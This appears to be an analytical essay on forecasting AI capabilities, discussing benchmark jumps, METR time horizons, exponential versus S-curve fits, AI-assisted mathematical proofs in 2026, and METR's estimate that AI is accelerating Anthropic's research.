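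Testing people on the ECI's benchmarks would not supply the missing point either. Lewis argues that a single score works for models because they are similar to one another, just as IQ works for people because human brains are similar. But the abilities that vary together in people differ from those that vary together in language models, so a person's ECI would depend heavily on which benchmarks Epoch happened to include.

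The AGI score and Google DeepMind's profiles have a human reference point, so they can show which abilities are still missing, but not how long those abilities will take to develop. To estimate that, researchers would need repeated results on the same tests, with scores above the minimum for the weakest abilities. GPT-5 still scored zero on storing long-term memories, so there is not yet a rate of progress to extrapolate for that ability.

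## Which jumps and plateaus of leading models were real?

When a score jumps or plateaus, a forecaster can check whether scores on other tests did the same. A low ceiling, a faulty answer key or a helpful harness affects one test, but a change in the models themselves should also appear in tests that other people built and scored differently. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence of a real change if developers have trained their models for all of them.

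### The stall reported in late 2024

Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report from November 2024, described a growing view in Silicon Valley that making models larger no longer improved them as quickly as before. The supply of training text is limited, and Scott Stevenson, who runs a legal AI company, said that relying on language data alone was bound to hit a wall. Marcus called it a fantasy that scaling would turn language models into AGI. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman posted that there was no wall. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggested human-level AI by 2026 or 2027. The article gives no test results for either side.

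Two months earlier, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. By the company's own figures, its previous flagship, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, while o1 solved 74%. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from about half to more than three-quarters, and the ranking in competitive programming rose from the 11th percentile of human contestants to the 89th.

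Scores on an outside test also jumped in December 2024. According to ARC Prize, scores on its first puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. A preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 76%. Other abilities hardly improved. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for programming and data analysis, but not for personal writing. The jump was real, but it was largest on problems whose answers a computer can check, which are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning.

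The best test of the older method, pretraining larger models on more text, came in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest pretrained model up to then. It beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks but scored 37% on the AIME mathematics benchmark, where o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model, scored 87%. Scaling up pretraining still worked, but it had become an expensive way to improve a model at mathematics. Scaling laws predict shrinking gains like these even when pretraining has not reached a limit.

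So one source of gains had slowed, and another had taken over. Epoch AI later estimated that the ECI, its index of many benchmarks, began growing faster around April 2024, so the index shows no plateau at the time of the reports. But the index is not fully independent evidence if Lewis is right that newer benchmarks favour the skills of reasoning models.

### The doubts of late 2025

Many users found GPT-5, released in August 2025, less of an advance than they had expected, and a second wave of pessimism followed. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away and that AI agents still lacked basic abilities, such as continuing to learn.

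GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4, but users already had most of that improvement with o1, released eight months before GPT-5. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 142 and GPT-5 150, so about two-thirds of the 24-point gain came with o1. The remaining eight points came at a rate of between 11 and 12 a year, which was slower than in the year that followed but still substantial.

METR's time horizons show no stall either. In its January 2026 table, the 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 214 minutes for GPT-5. It had been doubling about every three months when people became disappointed. The growth of training runs had paused, at least at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which suggests that its gains came largely from better training after pretraining.

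Opinions changed after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Karpathy wrote in January that within weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming by hand, with autocomplete, to leaving about 80% to agents. Opus 4.5 scored 38% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 10% to 18% for versions of GPT-5.

Yet METR's horizon rose only from 214 minutes to 320 in the same table, a doubling time of about six months. On this measure, AI improved faster while people were losing faith in it than when they regained it. The estimates are uncertain, so the difference between the two rates may be noise, but they show no sudden leap at Opus 4.5. Karpathy's explanation was that coding agents had crossed a threshold of coherence around December. An agent that needs constant correction saves little time, so a modest gain in reliability can change how people work.

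### Leaps on single benchmarks

Scores on some individual benchmarks rose much more abruptly than the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Leading models scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 and 84.6% in February 2026. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. Over the same period, the ECI rose by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year, reaching 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

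Benchmark scores can jump while the index rises steadily because each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. On Epoch's logistic curve, the width of that range is proportional to the benchmark's spread, which is 1/α index points, where α is the curve's slope. A model scores 5% when its ability is 2.94 spreads below the benchmark's difficulty and 95% when it is 2.94 spreads above. If the spread is 2.5 points, a value assumed here for illustration, the climb from 5% to 95% takes 14.7 points, or about a year of progress.

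With models that gain 15 points a year, scores at three-month intervals would be 5%, 19%, 51%, 83% and 96%. A year before the first of these, the score would have been about 0.01%. Anyone watching only this benchmark would see a long plateau, then a leap, then another plateau.

The table applies the same assumed spread to the three benchmarks. If the benchmarks had this spread and models improved on them as fast as on the index, the last two columns would match.

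| Benchmark | Change in score | Months | Index points needed | Points gained at 14–16 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% to 84.6% | 9 | 13 | 10.5–12 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 14 | 17 | 16–19 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% to 62.7% | under 6 | 14.5 | under 8 |

Steady progress could explain nearly all of the first two jumps. The FrontierMath scores are also not directly comparable, because the first comes from the original 50 problems and the last from a corrected set of 43. Epoch's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so some of the rise may come from the corrections.

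ARC-AGI-3 rose about twice as fast as the calculation allows. The climb was steady, at a little over 30 index points a year both before and after Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July 2026. The benchmark's curve may be steeper than assumed, and a spread of about 1.2 points would bring it into line with the index. Or models may have improved faster at exploring unfamiliar environments than at other things. Scores from one benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same scores.

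The table's conclusions about the other two benchmarks also depend on the assumed spread. With a spread of 5 points, the climb from 5% to 95% would take two years, and all three benchmarks would show a jump well beyond the index. To rule out a local leap, researchers would first have to estimate each benchmark's spread from many models' results on other tests.

Leaps of this kind are common partly because designers want benchmarks that current models fail, since those are the most useful. Scores on a new benchmark therefore tend to start near zero, just below the steep part of the curve. For example, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a month after a model had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A forecaster who follows the newest benchmarks will keep seeing abrupt rises even if the models improve steadily.

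Changing the harness can affect a score as much as a new model does. ARC Prize published Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day, using different harnesses, so the difference is not progress over time. With the assumed spread, it corresponds to 16 index points, as much as the ECI gains in a year. The conversion is sensitive to small changes in the score near the top of the scale, and if the higher score had been 99%, the difference would have been ten points. Even so, a chart that mixed the two harnesses would exaggerate progress considerably. ARC Prize treats the lower score, from the standard harness, as the comparable one, although a standard harness can understate what a model does in ordinary use if it discards reasoning that a customer's software would keep.

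### Claude Mythos Preview

A jump on an index of many benchmarks is harder to attribute to the shape of one test's score curve. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published scores on its own version of the ECI, which combines outside benchmarks with internal ones. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above it.

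*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, explains that Anthropic estimated the change in slope in more than one way. If the line bends at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. If it bends at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The larger ratio depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview, so anything unusual about that model's score directly affects it.

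The blog's title comes from the larger ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace equal 8.6 months of earlier progress. But its author also read the scores off Anthropic's graph as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, an eight-point gain that would have taken six months at the old rate. This doesn't quite match the fitted slope of 67.4 points a year, which implies a gain of about 11 points in those two months. AI Impacts' method subtracts the time that passed, so the discontinuity was between four and seven months, far below its threshold of ten years.

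The evidence for the jump was weaker on outside measures. Marcus replied that Mythos Preview was near the trend on the ECI. Naam used Claude to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and also got a less impressive result, though Forecasting AI Futures noticed that his figure for one older model did not match the published score. Even if the conversion is right, Mythos Preview could be near the industry's trend and still far above the trend for Anthropic's own models.

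METR's tests could not settle whether the jump was real. By the blog's estimate, the jump on the index corresponds to 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would take it from about 12 hours to 87. METR could say only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few harder tasks. Anthropic found that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. That result is consistent with a long horizon, but three tasks is a very small sample.

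Later models are better evidence of whether the pace had changed. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell on Anthropic's old trend line. On Epoch's index, the best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, whereas a slope of 67.4 points a year would have added about 27 points between April and September 2026. In November, METR analyzed Anthropic's index and found that growth had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is close to the smaller of Anthropic's two ratios.

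The jump may have come from the model's size. The blog cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus line. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train it and that more or better pretraining explained much of the gain. That much compute would be close to the industry's long-run trend but could still have been a large step for Anthropic. The company credited human research and withheld the details. If a larger training run was the main cause, the model really was a large step up, but the new slope would last only as long as compute grew by a similar amount with each new model.

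### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The most surprising results of 2026 came from outside the benchmarks. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a computer science blog, notes that OpenAI put its result into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step of a proof. Hours before the announcement,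 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had made on the problem. They were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, so human mathematicians already had a promising approach.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, came next. It concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. If the hypothesis is true, all of these inputs, apart from some well-understood cases, lie on the line where the real part is one-half. Their positions determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value.

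AI systems approached the proof in stages. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a related result, which two of the company's mathematicians examined. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once (706 by Understanding AI's count), including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker hypothesis, the zeros stay away from the edge of the region where they could lie but need not be on the line. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime.

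On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, the mathematics library that Lean users share and maintain, issued a statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof" are correct, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

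Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* gives the answers. The statement uses a definition already in Mathlib, which Alpöge did not write, and a separate tool confirmed that the code proves it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also rebuilt it on an isolated machine and got an identical file, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

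There is therefore very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians don't yet understand why. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that the proof is extremely likely to be correct and that no human understands it yet. Alpöge admits he has not mastered the parts that Claude worked out.

The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge also claims to have proved a generalized version. The certificate also doesn't cover the 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes that he and Buckmaster posted the same day, which claims a stronger result than OpenAI's. Nobody outside their team had checked that paper when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says the proof depends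 on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that in early December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof.

No benchmark predicted these results. FrontierMath showed that models had become very strong at hard problems with known answers, but Astra had solved nearly all the problems in its top tier by early September, so the benchmark could not measure any further improvement. It also doesn't test whether a model can prove something no human has proved. The companies used unreleased models with no public scores for both Millennium problems, so outsiders could not extrapolate from those models' earlier results.

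Forecasters did not expect the Riemann proof either. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, guessed in October that no proof could be expected before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Partial results on the problem itself gave the best warning, but even those were hard to interpret. Keating called the step from the quasi-Riemann result to the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking than the earlier step.

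The jump was abrupt partly because an argument with a gap doesn't count as a proof, and partly because of the scale of the effort. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes problem, which is roughly a hundred years of running time for a single agent. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives an estimated cost of at least $10 million, or about $11 per agent-hour. Benchmarks rarely allow anything like this effort on one question.

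AI agents that rarely succeed can still make a discovery if they make enough attempts and a program such as Lean can pick out the one that works. Suppose 10,000 agents each make one independent attempt at a proof. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%. At one in 100,000 it is 10%, and at one in 10,000 it is 63%. In all three cases, the agents would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. Real agents share their work, so their attempts are not independent, but the example shows how agents that improve steadily could suddenly solve a famous problem.

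Within mathematics, the jump passes the test of several measures moving together. Two companies made rapid progress on different problems, benchmark scores rose, and outsiders confirmed the Riemann proof. It is much less clear whether the jump extends beyond mathematics. Sutherland had once said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Yudkowsky called the problem the obvious early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. In a new METR evaluation, published on the same day as Alpöge's proof, models designed tests of AI, and researchers judged none of the tests useful. METR probably did not evaluate the model Alpöge had used, so the comparison is indirect, but other measures of judgment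 would have to rise before the mathematical results could count as a general jump.

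## Can the data tell steady growth from slowing or speeding up?

In METR's January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 31 times as long, or about five doublings. METR also gave doubling times for three different periods, and they lead to very different dates for reaching a horizon of one working month.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches a working month |
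|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |

The dates illustrate how sensitive an extrapolation is and are not forecasts. They differ by 17 months only because each fit starts in a different year. The starting value matters much less, since METR's later revision of Opus 4.5's horizon to 293 minutes delays the dates by 11 to 25 days. The required success rate matters more. METR first estimated the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, eight and a half doublings short of a month. At the same doubling times, the dates would run from December 2027 to June 2030.

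No choice of time window is neutral. A long window includes models trained with older methods, but a short one leaves few points to fit. Halving both the period and the number of models almost triples the uncertainty in the slope.

METR's later measurements fit the fastest rate best. Claude Mythos Preview came out about four and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then, the three doubling times would have produced horizons of about 15, 11 and 9 hours. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but estimates this long are too uncertain to rule out the slower rates. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the predictions from all three doubling times.

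### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

All three extrapolations assume that growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. The main alternative is an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, which rises ever faster until an inflection point and then levels off. One version is

*h* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *h* is the horizon at time *t*, *K* the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *t*₀ the date of the inflection point, where *h* is half of *K*. Long before that date, the exponential term is so much larger than 1 that the formula is almost the same as *h* = *K*·e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth.

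The percentage by which the S-curve falls below that exponential is exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. For example, it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%. The table starts each curve at about one hour.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 hours | S-curve, ceiling 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
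| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three doublings, the two S-curves differ by about 7%, although one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other. A measured horizon can be off by a factor of two, and an S-curve does not fall to half the exponential's value until it reaches its inflection point. Scores alone may therefore give little warning of a plateau until growth is already slowing.

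### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025), and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. METR had reported that an S-curve would put the inflection point far in the future.

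They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their view, progress from larger models and more data had slowed, and the introduction of reasoning had kept overall ability rising. Their second model is

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and each component follows its own S-curve over time. Reasoning counts as zero for models without it. The fit puts the inflection of the base component at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Only another breakthrough as large as reasoning would prevent the plateau.

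A series of S-curves can look exponential if their effects multiply. Suppose each new technology raises ability tenfold over three years and then adds nothing more. If a new one arrives every three years, ability keeps growing tenfold in each period. When no successor arrives, growth stops, even though the curve looked the same during the last technology's three years as it did during the earlier ones.

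The paper compares how closely several curves match the 15 horizons. All the errors are in-sample, meaning the researchers measured them on the same data they used to fit each curve.

| Curve | Adjustable constants | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 3 | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 6 | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 6 | 2,875 |

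These errors are weak evidence against exponential growth. The version in the last row can reproduce METR's exponential if γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched the error of 340. It did eight times worse because the researchers fitted it to success rates on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons. The paper warns that such comparisons are unfair.

The sum of squared errors also depends mostly on the newest models. Missing a four-minute horizon by half adds 4 to the total, while missing a 200-minute horizon by 5% adds 100. The single S-curve therefore had to match the last few models closely but could be far off for the early ones in percentage terms. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model.

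### What happened next

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists the paper first among slowdowns that forecasters had predicted too early. He reproduces a chart that adds the next model released after the analysis. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and METR estimated leading horizons around June 2025 at between one hour and three and a half, so the single S-curve implied a ceiling of between two and seven hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, was about 12 hours, which is above that ceiling.

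The two-part model allowed more growth, but it still followed METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, until July. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, that trend would have reached about eight hours by the time of Mythos Preview in April, half of METR's minimum estimate for that model. The plateau forecast and the exponential trend it was meant to replace were both too low.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani had said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their general point holds even though their curve failed. Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, and his example of the airspeed record fits their theory of successive technologies. Turbojets and later engines replaced propellers, and each technology improved until it reached its limits.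 Aircraft using the last of them reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

He objects that a trend need not level off just when someone analyses it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilize, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to slow, but both trends continued. He chose these cases because the forecasts were wrong, so they don't show how often predictions of a slowdown fail.

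### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people remain susceptible can estimate when the epidemic will slow. AI forecasters know a lot about the cost of data centres, but they don't know why scaling laws work or whether they will continue to hold.

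For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend should last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer is unlikely to have arrived just before the end. In one version of the rule, a trend that has lasted *T* years has an *s*/(*T* + *s*) chance of ending within the next *s* years. He dates the current era of AI from 2019 and gets a median of seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two.

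The answer depends on when the trend began, and Alexander's version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024. By October 2026 the newer trend had lasted two and a half years, which gives a 44% chance of another change within two years. If a new trend started in October 2025, the chance is 67%. The next change could also be a further acceleration, since the rule doesn't predict the direction of the change.

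### Can horizons grow faster than exponentially?

A constant doubling time assumes that going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks is as hard for an AI as going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. It may be easier, because a model that has learned the planning and error correction needed for a one-week task might need little more for a two-week task. People can work on a project for years without learning a new skill for each doubling of its length. If a model had the same general skills, its success rate might stay above 50% at every task length, which would make its horizon infinite.

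Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the model completes each with probability *p*, and any mistake fails the task. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, is then about 0.693/(1 − *p*) steps. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps and 0.1% gives 693. If the error rate halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months. If it instead falls by the same amount each month, the horizon grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite when the error rate reaches zero. Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, which raises the horizon. But the last errors may be the hardest to remove, and the error rate would then never reach zero.

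Suppose the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take 364 days, instead of 445 if the doubling time stayed constant. No number of doublings would take more than 890 days, so a forecast starting in November 2025 would reach an infinite horizon in May 2028. If each doubling were only 5% shorter than the last, the infinite horizon would come nearly two and a half years later, but the first five doublings would take 403 days, a difference of 39 days that would be hard to detect in METR's data.

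Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. It fitted each curve to early results, used it to predict scores over the next six months, then added another result and repeated this. This is stricter than measuring in-sample errors, as the S-curve paper did, because the curves are tested on data they were not fitted to. Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizon, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

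The straight line did clearly worse than curves that speed up on three of four measures. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. Epoch also didn't test an S-curve, so its comparison doesn't show whether growth will level off.

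### The acceleration of 2024

Two straight lines with different slopes may fit past data as well as a steadily accelerating curve, but they lead to different forecasts. If reasoning models caused a one-time speedup, the new rate might continue for years, but if progress is continually accelerating, a forecast based on even the recent rate will be too low.

Epoch's capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024, when the fitted trend line bends, than before. o1-preview came out five months later, but it may still have caused the acceleration. The fitted line can bend but can't jump, so if scores rose suddenly, the best fit may bend early to meet the higher scores.

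Adding a break always improves the fit a little, even when the true trend is straight. One method in Epoch's comparison therefore accepts a break only if it reduces the error enough to justify the extra constants. With 20 models and one break, the squared error has to fall by at least 26%.

The fourth measure, an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be smaller in other kinds of work.

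A total can also speed up without any of its parts doing so. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total's growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. The growth rate will stop rising once Anthropic makes up nearly all of the total, unless Anthropic speeds up. Forecasters who combine several companies' results in one trend need to check for this effect.

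### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated a possible second acceleration in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at Anthropic by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

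The main result is the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR's own judgment is less precise. As Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes it, METR believes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

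The 95% interval for the AECI result, 1.5 to 2.8, covers random variation in one analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration is smaller. For example, a current rate of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 15, but only 1.4 times an earlier rate of 20. Infobae reports that METR also thinks Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

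Outsiders cannot see the acceleration clearly because much of it is in unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October 2026. Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

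Mixing released and unreleased models can exaggerate an acceleration if the analyst doesn't date them in the same way. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year and companies release models three months after training them. If the analyst dates the early models by release and the last one by the end of its training, a year of progress will seem to have taken nine months, and the apparent rate will be 20 points a year.

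### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Two earlier Anthropic estimates may seem to contradict the finding of a doubling. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). The report added that Anthropic was less sure of this than before because its tests were saturating. The September system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi.

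The figures are closer than they look because they measure different things. METR's 1.9 is the current pace of research relative to the past pace, while Anthropic's estimates are the pace with AI relative to the pace without it. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the past pace, and AI would be making research about 1.6 times as fast. That is consistent with both of Anthropic's estimates.

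The rival explanation is that Anthropic was putting more into its research. METR's finding on training compute does not rule out increases in other inputs, such as staff, computing for experiments and spending on training data. Rapid revenue growth could pay for all of these. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare progress with the total of these inputs instead of with time. If each unit of input brought as much progress as before, AI would not be needed to explain the acceleration. METR had data on staff numbers and computing, but the public cannot repeat the analysis.

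METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the company had done so. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even the full report would not settle the matter. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

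Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates from the same figure that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This is his personal view, and some of his colleagues at METR dispute it.

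AI can make individual researchers much faster while speeding up the company's progress only modestly. Suppose half of the time needed for progress is researchers' work and half is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, progress becomes about 1.85 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)). If AI only doubles the speed of the work, progress becomes about 1.33 times as fast. Even if the work took no time at all, progress would only be twice as fast unless AI also shortened the experiments or reduced the number needed.

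### Why feedback would break a fitted trend

Extending a line fitted to past scores is reliable only if whatever produced those scores continues in the same way. For most of the period covered by METR's and Epoch's data, people did nearly all AI research, so the ability of the latest model had little effect on how soon the next one arrived. If AI now does a substantial part of the work, each better model brings the next one sooner. The slope then depends on how capable the models are, and the older points contain almost no information about the size of that effect.

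Diminishing returns work in the opposite direction, since later improvements may take more research than earlier ones. As an illustration, suppose that an index has been rising by 15 points a year and that from now on research speed doubles with every 30 points gained. Let *A* be the number of points gained from now, and let the research needed for each further point double every *d* points. Then

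d*A*/d*t* = 15 × 2^(*A*/30 − *A*/*d*).

| Research needed for each further point | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 18 | 51 | 87 |
| Doubles every 30 points | 15 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Doubles every 15 points | 13 | 23 | 27 |

In the middle row, faster research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so the old line continues. In the first row, growth mathematically becomes infinite after 2.9 years. Real progress would reach some limit earlier, but the old line would stop being useful long before that limit. After one year the three gains are only five points apart, and a single unusual model can cause a difference that large. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend.

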